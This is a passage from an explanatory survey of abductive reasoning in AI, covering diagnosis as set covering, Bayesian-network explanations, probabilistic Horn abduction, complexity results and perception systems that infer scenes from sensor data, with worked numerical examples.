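Checking one assumption can require another. Suppose that a truck cannot have passed if the depot was closed, that the depot was closed unless staff were in, and that staff were in if the council ordered overtime. Logic programs usually treat "staff were not in" as true when they cannot prove that staff were in. After assuming that a truck passed, the computer therefore has to prove that staff were in, and if overtime is abducible, it assumes overtime. Its explanation is then "a truck passed and the council ordered overtime". Kakas and colleagues interpret this as a kind of argument, in which every assumption must withstand attack and the program may add assumptions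 to defend it. Overtime on a Sunday may be a sensible addition or an ad hoc one, and the procedure treats both alike because it assigns no weights to assumptions.

The procedure can return a wrong explanation when a statement in a program depends on its own negation through an odd number of steps, as in "p if not p", although Kakas and colleagues think such programs are very rare in practice.

*The CIFF Proof Procedure for Abductive Logic Programming with Constraints* (Mancarella, Terreni and colleagues, 2009) describes CIFF, a system whose answers consist of assumptions and values for the variables in the question. A user who asks which street is wet might get the answer Mill Lane, with the assumption that a truck passed along it. CIFF also handles arithmetic, so an answer can state that the truck passed before six without giving an exact time. In the paper's tests, CIFF performed about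 as well as three other systems, and it could handle variables with an unlimited range of values.

In s(CASP), a later system described in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), a programmer can declare a statement abducible in one line. The system then adds two rules, one under which the statement holds unless its opposite does and one under which the opposite holds unless the statement does, so the search can try either. Researchers are still working on what the rules in abductive programs mean. Logic allows rules from effect to cause as well as from cause to effect. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) follows earlier work by Rückschloß and Weitkämper in interpreting the rules as causal and the abducibles as external premises.

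### Diagnosis as covering the symptoms

Medical programs of the 1980s often used a simpler structure: a list of disorders, a list of symptoms, and links showing which disorders can cause which symptoms. James Reggia and his colleagues treated diagnosis with this structure as a version of the set covering problem in mathematics. A set of disorders covers the patient's symptoms if each symptom has a possible cause in the set, and a diagnosis is a cover that is also simple in some sense.

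In *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Peng and Reggia (1986) compared several senses of "simple". One is to use as few disorders as possible. A looser one, irredundancy, requires only that removing any disorder would leave a symptom uncovered, which is what "minimal" meant in the street example. They preferred irredundancy because a program that minimised the number of disorders would never consider two very common disorders if one very rare disorder covered the same symptoms, even though a doctor might consider them.

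Suppose the rare disorder has a probability of 0.001, the two common ones have a probability of 0.05 each, all three occur independently, and each always produces the symptoms it can cause. The rare disorder explains both of the patient's symptoms, while each common disorder explains one.

| Disorders present | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rare one only | 0.001 × 0.95 × 0.95 | 0.00090 |
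| Both common ones only | 0.999 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.00250 |

The pair is about 2.8 times as probable as the rare disorder, even though it involves two disorders instead of one. The rare disorder would be more probable if the common disorders each had a probability below about 0.03, or if each produced its symptom only half the time, which would cut the pair's figure to a quarter, about 0.00062.

Peng and Reggia derived a general formula that makes these trade-offs explicit. It multiplies three quantities: how likely the disorders are to cause the symptoms that are present, how likely they are not to cause the symptoms that are absent, and the prior odds of the disorders. Their small example compares one disorder with a prior of 0.01 to a pair with priors of 0.1 and 0.2. The single disorder scores 0.00004 and the pair scores 0.013, partly because eight times in ten the single disorder causes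 another symptom that the patient does not have.

Peng and Reggia concluded that the smallest cover, meaning the smallest set of disorders that can explain all the symptoms, is a good guide only if all the disorders are rare, about equally probable, and usually produce their symptoms. Medicine does not meet these conditions, because the probabilities of diseases and the strengths of their links to symptoms differ by factors of up to a million. It is safer to consider every irredundant cover, meaning one that would leave a symptom unexplained if any disorder were removed, but this can also miss the best diagnosis. Adding a common disorder that explains a symptom well can make a diagnosis more probable, even if the disorders already in it occasionally produce that symptom. Peng and Reggia therefore proposed finding the most probable irredundant covers and then checking slightly larger ones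 nearby. Their formula assumes that disorders occur independently, which they admitted is sometimes unrealistic.

### Explanations in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can represent longer chains of cause and effect. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows run from each node to the ones it directly influences. Each node has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of any complete set of values.

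An explanation in such a network can mean two things. The "most probable explanation" is the most probable assignment of values to all the unobserved nodes. The other kind is the most probable assignment to only the nodes we care about, found by summing over the possible values of the rest. Researchers usually call this the MAP (maximum a posteriori) hypothesis, although some older papers use that name for the full assignment.

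Suppose that, given the test results, a patient is healthy with probability 0.4 and ill with probability 0.6, and the illness has three equally probable subtypes. The most probable full assignment is "healthy", at 0.4, since "ill with subtype A", B or C each have probability 0.2. But if we only want to know whether the patient is ill, the most probable answer is yes. Dividing the illness into more subtypes would make each one less probable without changing how likely the patient is to be ill.

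In *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, Park and Darwiche (2004) point out that people often use the full assignment as a shortcut when diagnosing machines. This assignment also includes the inputs and outputs of every component, which the diagnosis doesn't need, and the health states it gives the components are usually not the most probable ones taken together. Choosing the most probable state of each component separately does not solve the problem either.

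A network in Poole (1991), *Representing Bayesian Networks within Probabilistic Horn Abduction*, shows why. A building has a fire with probability 0.01, and someone tampers with its alarm with probability 0.02. The alarm sounds with probability 0.99 if there is only a fire, 0.85 if there is only tampering, 0.5 if there are both, and 0.0001 if there is neither. People leave with probability 0.88 if the alarm sounds and 0.001 if it does not. Someone reports that people are leaving with probability 0.75 if they are and 0.01 if they are not. Suppose a report comes in. The figures give these probabilities:

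| What happened | Probability given the report |
|---|---|
| Tampering, no fire | 0.40 |
| Neither (usually a mistaken report) | 0.37 |
| Fire, no tampering | 0.23 |
| Both | 0.002 |

The most probable combination is tampering without a fire. But tampering on its own has a total probability of only 0.40, so it probably did not happen. A fire probably did not happen either. Combining these two answers gives "neither", which is not the most probable combination. For deciding whether to call the fire brigade, the 0.23 probability of a fire matters more than any of these answers.

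The network's explanation also changes with new evidence. Smoke appears with probability 0.9 in a fire and 0.01 otherwise. If someone then sees smoke, the probability of a fire rises to 0.96, and that of tampering falls from 0.40 to 0.03, because the fire now accounts for the report.

### Rules with probabilities attached

David Poole combined rules and probabilities in a system he called probabilistic Horn abduction, after Horn clauses, which are rules with a set of plain conditions and at most one conclusion. The rules are certain, and every uncertainty becomes an assumption with a prior probability. For example, to express that a passing truck leaves the street wet with probability 0.95, one writes that the street is wet if a truck passed and the water had not dried, and gives the assumption that the water had not dried a probability of 0.95.

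Since an explanation $D$ entails the observations, their likelihood given $D$ is 1, and Bayes's rule simplifies:

$$P(D \mid O) = \frac{P(D)}{P(O)}, \qquad P(D) = \prod_{h \in D} P(h), \qquad P(O) = \sum_{D} P(D)$$

The program multiplies the priors of the assumptions in each minimal explanation and adds the products. This requires the assumptions to be independent and the explanations to be mutually exclusive and to cover every possibility. If two assumptions are related, Poole invents another hypothesis as their common cause. He proved that the system can represent any Bayesian network whose variables have a finite number of values.

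Poole (1993) demonstrates the method in *Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks* with three inverters wired in a row. An inverter is a circuit component that turns "on" into "off" and "off" into "on". Each one works with probability 0.95, has shorted and passes its input through unchanged with probability 0.03, or has blown and always outputs "off" with probability 0.02. The input is equally likely to be on or off. We see that it is off and that the final output is off too. Three working inverters would have turned it on, so at least one is faulty. The program finds eight explanations, each of which also includes the input being off:

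| Explanation | Prior |
|---|---|
| Only inverter 1 has shorted | 0.01354 |
| Only inverter 2 has shorted | 0.01354 |
| Only inverter 3 has shorted | 0.01354 |
| Inverter 3 has blown | 0.01000 |
| Inverter 1 has blown, the others work | 0.00903 |
| Inverter 2 has blown and inverter 3 has shorted | 0.00030 |
| All three have shorted | 0.0000135 |
| Inverter 1 has blown, the others have shorted | 0.000009 |

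The probabilities of these explanations add up to 0.05996, the probability of the observation. To find the probability that inverter 2 works given the observation, we add the probabilities of the explanations in which it works and divide by 0.05996. The fourth explanation doesn't specify whether inverter 2 works, because a blown third inverter outputs "off" whatever its input, so we include 95 per cent of that explanation's probability. The result is 0.76. The same method gives about 0.61 for inverter 1 and 0.60 for inverter 3. Each inverter is therefore probably working, although at least one is not.

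The first five explanations make up more than 99 per cent of the total, so a program could stop there and lose little. Poole describes a search that always extends the most probable partial explanation. The summed probabilities of the unfinished explanations limit how much the search can still be missing, so the user can stop it at any time and get an answer with a known margin of error.

### How hard the search is

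Peng and Reggia estimated that even a very limited medical problem involves 50 to 100 disorders. Fifty disorders form about a million billion possible sets, so a program needs a way to find a good set without trying them all. Whether such a method exists depends on what the rules may contain.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method always solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Many puzzles belong to a class called NP, in which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving them, and whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP.

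Finding some explanation is easy if every rule has a conclusion, there are no constraints or negations, and we have observed only that things are present. *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2003) lists this among the few tractable cases. The program can assume everything at once, since no assumption can contradict another. If the observations still do not follow, there is no explanation. Otherwise, the program removes assumptions one at a time, putting back any needed to derive the observations, and ends with a minimal explanation. Which one it finds depends on the order of removal, so it may be a poor one.

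This method can fail when there are constraints, because assuming every hypothesis at once may produce a contradiction. Finding a consistent explanation can then be as hard as solving a puzzle with yes-or-no unknowns and conditions such as "x is yes, or y is no, or z is yes", which is a standard NP-complete problem. Each unknown in the puzzle becomes two incompatible hypotheses, one for yes and one for no, and each condition becomes a symptom that any of its three parts would explain. A consistent explanation of all the symptoms is then a solution to the puzzle. In a 1991 paper, Tom Bylander, Dean Allemang, Michael Tanner and John Josephson identified incompatible hypotheses as one of three main sources of difficulty. The others are hypotheses that cancel each other's effects and having to find the most plausible combination rather than just any explanation.

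Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed in 1995 that if the theory can contain any statements of propositional logic (logic without variables for objects), deciding whether an explanation exists is complete for a class called $\Sigma_2^P$. This class is thought to be harder than NP because even checking a candidate is hard, since it requires showing both that the candidate is consistent and that it entails the observations. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) reports their further result that deciding whether every explanation contains a given assumption is about equally hard. *Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard* (Nordh and Zanuttini, 2005) covers the case where observations and assumptions can include the absence of things. Unless P equals NP, the only tractable rule languages in that case are those that can do little more than state that two things are always the same or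 always opposite.

The number of explanations can be a problem. If twenty streets are wet, and either a truck or a burst main on each street could be responsible, there are $2^{20}$ minimal explanations, more than a million. Selman and Levesque (1990) concluded in *Abductive and Default Reasoning* that probably no general method can do better than listing all the explanations.

Park and Darwiche showed that the difficulty for Bayesian networks depends on the question. The table compares their results with those for logic, with each problem stated as a yes-or-no question.

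| Problem | How hard it is |
|---|---|
| Does an explanation exist? Rules without constraints or negation, observations of presence only | Polynomial time |
| The same with Horn clauses, including constraints | NP-complete |
| The same with any propositional theory | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Does some full assignment in a Bayesian network exceed a given probability? | NP-complete |
| Does the probability of the observations exceed a given value? | PP-complete |
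| Do some values of the chosen variables exceed a given probability? | $NP^{PP}$-complete |

PP is a class of problems that involve adding up a huge number of cases. In the last problem, a program must both search through the candidates and add up many cases to score each one. In the patient example, it had to add the probabilities of the three subtypes before it could compare "ill" with "healthy".

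Some networks are much easier than these results suggest. Standard algorithms for finding the best full assignment or the probability of the observations are fast when the treewidth is small, which roughly means that the program never has to consider many variables together. Small treewidth helps less when searching over chosen variables, because the program must add up the unwanted variables before comparing the others, and working in this order often requires enormous tables. Park and Darwiche proved that the problem stays NP-complete even in networks where no two nodes are connected by more than one path. If only a few variables are of interest, the program can score every combination of their values. For other cases, they proposed local search, which improves a guess through small changes. They report that it gave accurate answers in many networks, but it comes with no guarantee.

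These results all concern the worst case. In a well-designed machine, faults are rare and a few explanations have nearly all the probability, as with the inverters. A search that starts with the most probable explanations can therefore stop early.

### Where the rules come from

Somebody has to write the rules and list the permitted assumptions, and more computing cannot make up for what they leave out. Our street program has no rule about garden hoses. If a neighbour hosed the street, the program will still output "a truck or a burst main", with no sign that the true cause was missing. The program always faces the "best of a bad lot" problem because it can choose only from the permitted assumptions. The gap becomes visible only when no listed cause fits and the program reports that it has found no explanation.

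Poole lets whoever writes a theory add the hypothesis that something "is true for some other reason". Like the catch-all hypothesis that Lipton suggested, it completes the list of possible explanations, but someone has to guess its probability.

These limits matter little for three inverters, because an engineer can list all their parts and faults. Explaining everyday scenes takes far more knowledge. The Cyc project has spent decades encoding common sense by hand, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* counts the size of Cyc's knowledge base as an advantage for abduction. Some researchers now try to extract the rules from language models instead, as in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026). Whether the rules are written by hand or extracted from a model, the program starts from statements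 such as "the street is wet", which a robot or vision system must first get from a camera.

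## Working back from sensor data to the scene that caused it

A camera records how bright each point of an image is, and many different scenes could produce the same image. A dark patch on a road may be water, fresh tar or the shadow of a van. Deciding between them has the form of an abduction, in which the image is the observation and the possible scenes are the hypotheses. A scene explains the image if a camera pointed at it would have recorded that image.

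Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, built a formal theory of robot perception on this idea in *Perception as Abduction* (2005). The theory grew out of a simpler problem in his *Robotics and the Common Sense Informatic Situation* (1996), in which a mobile robot has to work out a map from its sensor readings. The 1996 paper uses the definition of an explanation from abductive logic programming. The rules describe how objects affect the sensors, the observations are the readings, and the assumptions make up a map of the objects' positions and shapes.

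Suppose the robot's bumper switch closes at two places a metre apart. One long wall would explain both readings, and so would two separate boxes. Because motors and sensors are imprecise, a wall a few millimetres from the first would also fit. *Noise, Non-Determinism and Spatial Uncertainty* (1997) eases this problem by leaving the exact boundaries of objects uncertain.

### Looking again where something should be

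A camera image contains far more than a robot should try to explain. Shanahan illustrates this in *A Logical Account of Perception Incorporating Feedback and Expectation* (2002) with a photograph of a cluttered table. One block on the table has two halves of different colours, and one half is barely visible in shadow. A standard edge-finding program, set to report only strong edges, found six lines around the clearer half. A more sensitive setting would pick up the faint edges but also the grain of the table top, giving the robot too many lines to interpret.

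The robot has rules about blocks. A block has six rectangular faces in parallel pairs, each face has four straight borders, and a border produces an edge in the image unless something hides it. A marking on a surface, such as a shadow or a change of colour, also produces an edge. The six lines therefore fit two descriptions of the scene:

- A short block ends where the colour changes.
- A longer block continues into the shadow, and the colour change is only a marking on its surface.

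The short block seems the better explanation at first, because it accounts for the line between the colours without assuming any markings. But each description also predicts edges that the edge finder has not reported. If the block is short, a vertical edge should run down from the far end of the colour boundary. If it is long, its long edges should continue past the boundary. The system makes the edge finder more sensitive in those places, and the edge finder then detects the continuing edge but no vertical one. The long block becomes the better explanation.

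Shanahan ranks hypotheses with a score between 0 and 1. Each feature in the image has a strength, and a hypothesis starts with the total strength of the clear features it explains (those above 0.4), divided by one more than their number. His example has two incompatible hypotheses, here called A and B:

| Feature | Strength | Does A predict it? | Does B predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | Yes | No |
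| 2 | 0.63 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.81 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.72 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.81 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 0.20 | No | Yes |

Both hypotheses explain three clear features. A scores 2.16/4 = 0.54 and B scores 2.34/4 ≈ 0.58, so B leads. The system then checks the faint features. Feature 1 was too weak to count at the start, but it is strong enough to confirm a prediction, so it raises A's score. Feature 6 is so weak that the system treats it as missing, which lowers B's score. After one round A leads by 0.58 to 0.56, and after repeated rounds A settles at 0.80 and B at 0. Shanahan admits that B surely deserves more than 0 and attributes this result to the thresholds.

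Shanahan also worked out a version based on probability. It assumes that every clear feature a hypothesis leaves unexplained is noise, and that every predicted feature that is missing has some unusual cause, such as poor lighting. Each of these assumptions has the same small probability, and the program multiplies the probabilities together. A needs one assumption, for feature 5, and B needs three, for features 1, 2 and 6. If each assumption has a probability of 0.1, the posterior for A is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.001), or 0.99. If the probability is 0.5, the posterior falls to 0.8. This version depends only on how many features remain unexplained, not on how strong the clear features are. A hypothesis that explains 99 features out of 100 therefore does no better than one that explains 1 out of 2, and he preferred his first measure in this respect.

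In Shanahan and Randell's *A Logic-Based Formulation of Active Visual Perception*, a humanoid robot learns more about the objects in its workspace by interacting with them. Its procedure has the same steps as Peirce's account of inquiry. The final step, the check, can be changing a software setting, moving the camera, or even looking up somebody's number in a telephone directory.

There is little evidence that this works on real images. Shanahan's group built the method into the vision system of a robot with two arms and a pair of cameras. He called the first experiments promising but gave no success rates, and the results were quite sensitive to the choice of thresholds.

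### Drawing a guess and comparing it with the image

Shanahan's rules predict edges, while a more ambitious approach, analysis by synthesis, predicts the whole image. The program guesses what is in the scene, draws what that scene would look like, compares the drawing with the actual image, and changes the guess where they differ.

*Vision as Bayesian Inference* (Yuille and Kersten, 2006) starts its case for this approach by observing that images are ambiguous in small patches and much less so as a whole. It is often very hard to tell whether a small patch contains an edge, but a complete face is such a complicated pattern that it rarely appears by chance. A well-known photograph of a Dalmatian consists only of black and white blotches, and people take a long time to find the dog unless they already know it is there, in which case they see it at once. The problem is to get from the ambiguous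 patches to the right object quickly.

The program needs a generative model, a recipe for producing images at random. The first step is to choose a number of regions and give each one a type, such as face, letter, texture or smooth shading. The next steps are to set the details, such as the shape of a letter, and fill in the brightness of each point. For an image $I$ and a complete description $W$ of the regions, their types and their details, the prior $P(W)$ is the probability that the recipe generates $W$, and the likelihood $P(I \mid W)$ is the probability that $W$ then produces $I$. Bayes's rule combines them into the posterior $P(W \mid I)$.

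An image might show pieces of a letter B with a black bar across the gaps. The recipe could have produced it by drawing a whole B and laying the bar over it, or by scattering several fragments that happened to line up. The whole B is more probable because the fragments would need a coincidence. If no bar is visible, the fragments are more probable. They could still have lined up by chance, whereas a whole B would need a white bar that is invisible against the white background. Peirce's example of the torn sheet of paper works the same way.

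Trying every possible description is out of the question, so the program searches in a loop:

1. Fast detectors find edges and other simple cues and propose objects. For example, a few parallel bars may suggest an E, an F or just a set of bars.
2. The generative model works out what each proposed object would look like in that place.
3. The program compares this with the image. In Yuille and Kersten's example, an F accounts for almost all the features, so the program prefers it.
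4. It then tries another change, such as adding or removing a region, splitting or merging regions, or moving a boundary.

Whether the program accepts a change from description $W$ to description $W'$ depends partly on chance. In the standard form of this method, the probability of accepting is

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(W' \mid I)\; q(W' \to W)}{P(W \mid I)\; q(W \to W')}\right)$$

where $q(W \to W')$ is how often the detectors propose that change. Imagine that a face detector reacts to a pattern in the bark of a tree. Suppose it proposes changing "bark" to "face" one time in ten, and the reverse one time in a hundred, while "bark" is a thousand times as probable given the image. The program then accepts the face with probability 1/1000 × 0.01/0.1, or one in ten thousand, and if it ever does, it accepts the next proposal to change back. An overeager detector therefore wastes time, but in the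 long run it does not make the false description more common. Yuille and Kersten show a real case, in which a detector marked a face in a tree trunk and the generative model rejected it.

Here the detectors generate hypotheses and the generative model selects among them, so the "bad lot" problem reappears in two forms. A program whose recipe contains no dogs cannot find the Dalmatian, and one whose recipe includes them may still take far too long if no detector proposes a dog. Yuille and Kersten demonstrate the approach on example images but give no accuracy figures. They also allow a program to accept a very strong proposal without drawing anything, and detectors have since become much more reliable.

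### A car that goes out of sight

When one car is completely hidden behind another, even a perfect detector stops reporting it. A program that only follows detections would treat the hidden car as gone, then count it as a new car when it reappeared a few seconds later.

To deal with such cases, Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2019), in *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind*, combined neural detectors with logical abduction, following Shanahan's account of perception. Their system processes a video one frame at a time:

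1. A neural network draws a rectangular box around each car, pedestrian or cyclist in the new frame.
2. For each object that the system is already following, a standard formula predicts from the object's past motion where its box should now be.
3. The system measures how well each predicted box overlaps each detected box.
4. A logic program assigns every box and every followed object exactly one role. A box may continue an object's track, start a new track or be an error. A track may continue, pause, resume or end, or the program may ignore it.
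5. The program must explain these changes by events. It may assume that an object entered or left the view, that it went behind another object or came out again, or that the detector missed it.

These events are the abducibles, and constraints limit their use. For example, an object can go behind another only where their boxes overlap in the right way. Many combinations usually remain, so the program ranks them first by how few tracks they start and end, and then by how much the predicted boxes overlap the detected ones. The first criterion reflects the assumption that things generally go on existing.

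In the paper's example, a car disappears behind another car that is turning left. At time step 179, the program concludes that the first car is hidden behind the second. Using another rule, it assumes that a hidden car keeps moving as before, and predicts that the first car will reappear at step 202, at a particular point in the image. If that point is in front of the self-driving vehicle and the car is due to reappear soon, the system issues a warning, which the vehicle could use to slow down.

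The tests compared the system with and without abduction on videos from KITTI, filmed from a moving car, and from MOT 2017, which has more varied street scenes. The accuracy score starts at 100 per cent and subtracts missed objects, false detections and identity switches, all as a share of the objects actually present. An identity switch happens when the system loses an object and then follows it under a new label.

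| Videos | Accuracy without abduction | Accuracy with abduction | Identity switches without | Identity switches with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars | 45.7% | 50.5% | 1,097 | 165 |
| KITTI, pedestrians | 28.7% | 32.6% | 539 | 115 |
| MOT 2017 | 41.4% | 46.2% | 779 | 800 |

On KITTI, most of the improvement came from fewer identity switches, as one would expect if the program correctly infers that hidden objects still exist. For cars, abduction removed 1,149 errors overall, and switches account for 932 of them. On MOT 2017, identity switches did not fall, and the gain came from missing fewer objects. False detections rose in all three tests, for cars from 785 to 1,311, as can happen when a program assumes that objects persist and keeps following some that have left the scene.

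The absolute scores are low, partly because the system compares only the positions of boxes and ignores what the objects look like. Suchan and colleagues were not trying to build the best tracker, but they scored the tracks and did not measure how often a hidden object reappeared when and where the rules predicted, which is what a driver would most want to know. A longer follow-up, *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (2020), added videos from the MOT-20 collection.

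Abduction ran in real time on KITTI video, at about 34 frames per second. In artificial scenes, it processed more than 30 frames per second with up to ten heavily overlapping objects and about one per second with 50, but took about four seconds per frame with 100. The number of possible assignments grows very quickly with the number of objects, as the general results on the difficulty of abduction would suggest.

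### Correcting a network with logic

The driving system can use logic to override the detector's output, but the detector does not learn from these corrections. Abductive learning, a method from Zhi-Hua Zhou's group at Nanjing University, also uses such corrections to train the network.

*Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes a method modelled on Charles Bowditch's decipherment of Mayan numbers. Bowditch was studying a tablet that gives a span of time followed by a date, with some of the numbers drawn as the heads of gods. From experience with other calendars, he first read one head as 9, but the date calculated from that reading did not match the date on the tablet. He then limited his guesses to numbers whose signs looked similar, tried them until the arithmetic worked, and concluded that the head meant 1.

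*Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (2019) gives a computer a similar puzzle. The input is a row of handwritten symbols that form an equation in 0, 1, + and =, with a label that shows only whether the equation is correct. The computer has to work out which picture shows which symbol, and also which operation "+" stands for, since 1+1 might equal 0, 1 or 10. It is given the rules that an equation has the form X+Y=Z and that the operation works digit by digit from right to left.

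One equation from the paper goes through the loop as follows:

1. The untrained network looks at a correct equation with five symbols and reads it as 1 1 1 1 1.
2. The logic program looks for a rule for the operation that would make this a correct equation. There is none, because the reading contains neither "+" nor "=".
3. A search program guesses which symbols the network misread and replaces them with blanks, giving 1 _ 1 _ 1.
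4. The logic program fills the blanks. Each of the three numbers needs at least one digit, so in a row of five symbols the "+" must come second and the "=" fourth. The result is 1 + 1 = 1, together with the assumption that the operation turns two 1s into a 1.
5. The network trains on the corrected reading, with the second picture labelled "+" and the fourth labelled "=". It then reads all the equations again.

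Changing the second and fourth symbols is the smallest possible correction here, since any valid reading has to change both. The three digits may still be wrong, because the network was reading everything as 1, but other equations help to correct them. Suppose a second row, labelled incorrect, also comes out as 1 + 1 = 1. No rule can make the same equation both correct and incorrect, so the program has to change a digit in one of the rows, and the network gets its first example of a 0. The program may pick the wrong digit, so it needs to consider many equations at once.

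The formal goal is to make as many of the training equations as possible agree with their labels:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \text{(number of consistent equations)} \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta| \le M$$

Here $\delta$ is the set of symbols that the search program marks as misread, and $M$ is a limit on how many it may mark. Without the limit, the program could replace every symbol and always get a consistent result that had nothing to do with the pictures. With it, the method never moves far from what the network read, though it does not strictly look for the smallest correction. The search space is still large, because there are 24 ways to match four kinds of picture to four symbols and 64 possible sets of rules, which makes 1,536 combinations before counting the choices of which symbols to correct.

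The method worked much better than neural networks alone. Training used equations of 5 to 26 symbols, with 300 of each length. Training on only the 1,200 shortest, which had at most eight symbols, worked about as well as training on all 6,600. The competing networks did worse as the equations got longer, until they were close to guessing. Forty volunteers also did worse than abductive learning on an easier version of the task. They said they could easily tell the symbols apart, and Dai and colleagues think people tend to make mistakes when checking whether the rules are consistent. The network got better at recognising individual symbols during training, although it never saw a correct label for any of them. Another test was to judge whether the pieces on pictured chessboards could attack one another. The method was about 98 per cent accurate, against 74 per cent for an image network.

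These are artificial puzzles, and the paper's reviewers at NeurIPS 2019, a machine-learning conference, remarked on the "toy-ish nature of the experiments". The puzzles suit the method because arithmetic rules out nearly every wrong reading. Everyday knowledge is looser, and a rule such as "wet streets have a cause" would correct hardly any misread photographs.

The program must also choose when several corrections are possible. *Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees* (2023) compares four ways of choosing: at random, by the network's own probabilities, by the smallest change, and by averaging over the candidates. On two simple tasks all four exceeded 98 per cent accuracy, and none was clearly better. With enough examples and strict rules, the quality of each abduction apparently matters little, because wrong corrections tend to cancel out while right ones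 are consistent. *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* (2025) describes an attempt to make the method faster.

### Puzzles with a missing panel

Abductive learning picks one reading of each symbol and then repairs it. A system can instead keep every reading, each with its probability, and apply logic to all of them. *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach to Raven's matrices, a kind of puzzle common in intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of panels containing simple shapes, with the last panel missing. Hidden rules govern the number, position, type, size and colour of the shapes, and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options.

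A neural network looks at each panel and estimates, for instance, how probable it is that the panel contains two shapes or three. The system then calculates the probability of each possible rule $r$:

$$P(r \mid I_1,\dots,I_8) \;\propto \sum_{S \,\in\, \text{valid}(r)} \ \prod_{i=1}^{8} P(s_i = S_i)$$

In words, it takes each combination of readings that obeys the rule, multiplies the probabilities of the eight readings, and adds up the products.

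Suppose the panels of the first row contain 1, 2 and 3 shapes, and the two known panels of the last row contain 2 and 3. In the middle row the first panel has one shape, but the network is unsure about the other two. It gives the second panel 3 shapes with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2, and the third panel 4 shapes with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2. Consider two rules:

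- Under addition, the third panel has as many shapes as the first two together. The middle row can then be 1, 3, 4 (0.64) or 1, 2, 3 (0.04), which gives 0.68.
- Under counting up, each panel has one shape more than the last. The middle row can then only be 1, 2, 3, which gives 0.04.

If these are the only rules, addition has a posterior of 0.68/0.72, or about 0.94. The system applies the most probable rule to the last row and predicts that the missing panel has 2 + 3 = 5 shapes. It does the same for the other properties and chooses the option closest to the predicted panel. It can also draw the predicted panel, which most earlier programs could not do because they only scored the eight options.

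Zhang and colleagues trained the system on a single layout, in which shapes sit in a two-by-two grid, and tested it on that layout and six others. They used two versions of the puzzles, RAVEN and I-RAVEN, which differ in their wrong answer choices. A random guess is right 12.5 per cent of the time.

| Layout | RAVEN | I-RAVEN | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layouts | 65% | 77% | 84% |
| One shape in the centre | 77% | 90% | 95% |
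| Two-by-two grid (used in training) | 79% | 85% | 82% |
| Three-by-three grid | 29% | 46% | 80% |
| Two shapes side by side | 90% | 96% | 86% |
| Two shapes, one above the other | 91% | 97% | 82% |
| One shape inside another | 48% | 63% | 86% |
| A grid of shapes inside another shape | 43% | 61% | 82% |

The best competing neural network, trained on the same layout, scored 53 per cent on RAVEN and 23 per cent on I-RAVEN. Explicit rules helped the system apply what it had learned to new layouts.

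The network does poorly on the three-by-three grid because errors accumulate across shapes. If it identifies each shape correctly with probability 0.95, it gets every shape right in a panel of four with probability 0.81, and in a panel of nine with probability 0.63. On RAVEN, the network classified the size of single shapes with about 71 per cent accuracy in both grids, but it found the right rule for size 90 per cent of the time in the smaller grid and 65 per cent in the larger one.

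The system also relies on rules that the researchers wrote, choosing among them but not generating its own. During training it received the correct rule for each puzzle, though not the correct shapes, sizes or colours. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal system would discover the rules itself. Researchers have since built other solvers, including the algebraic method of *Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023), so the 2021 scores indicate what explicit abduction contributed at the time but are a poor guide to what machines can now achieve on such puzzles.

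### Is Abductive World Modeling abduction?

In September 2026, a team at the company Baize Tongjing Technology applied the word "abductive" to a different kind of system in *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning*. A world model is a neural network that learns to predict how a scene will develop. The team started from an existing world model, V-JEPA 2, which takes in 16 frames of video and predicts the next 16 as lists of numbers that summarise the frames, without generating the images.

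The team left V-JEPA 2 unchanged and added a second network on top that organises this information in three steps. The first step uses only the observed frames and sorts what they show into individual objects, up to eight in the physics tests. The second step uses these objects and both the observed and predicted frames to describe how each object moves. The third compares the objects in pairs, 28 pairs for eight objects, and describes how they interact, for example whether they touch. The paper's motto is "predict forward, then abduce backward", because the second network uses the predicted frames as evidence about what is going on in the scene.

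The combined system did better than V-JEPA 2 alone on all three sets of videos. The paper emphasises relative gains of 10.7, 16.8 and 68.0 per cent, which correspond to smaller differences in the scores themselves:

| Test | V-JEPA 2 | With the added network |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting physical outcomes (Physion++; 50 is guessing) | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| Questions about what happens next among colliding objects (CLEVRER) | 42.2% | 49.3% |
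| Naming the action in kitchen videos (EPIC-KITCHENS-100) | 25.7% | 43.1% |

Whether any of this is abduction depends on how the system reaches its description of the scene. Each of the other systems in this section checks several possible descriptions against, for example, faint edges, the image itself or the rules of arithmetic. The added network produces one description in a single pass, without generating alternatives, scoring them or testing whether the scene it describes would produce the video. It was also trained to match known facts about the objects, their motion and their contacts, so it learned to identify these properties as a detector learns to recognise cars.

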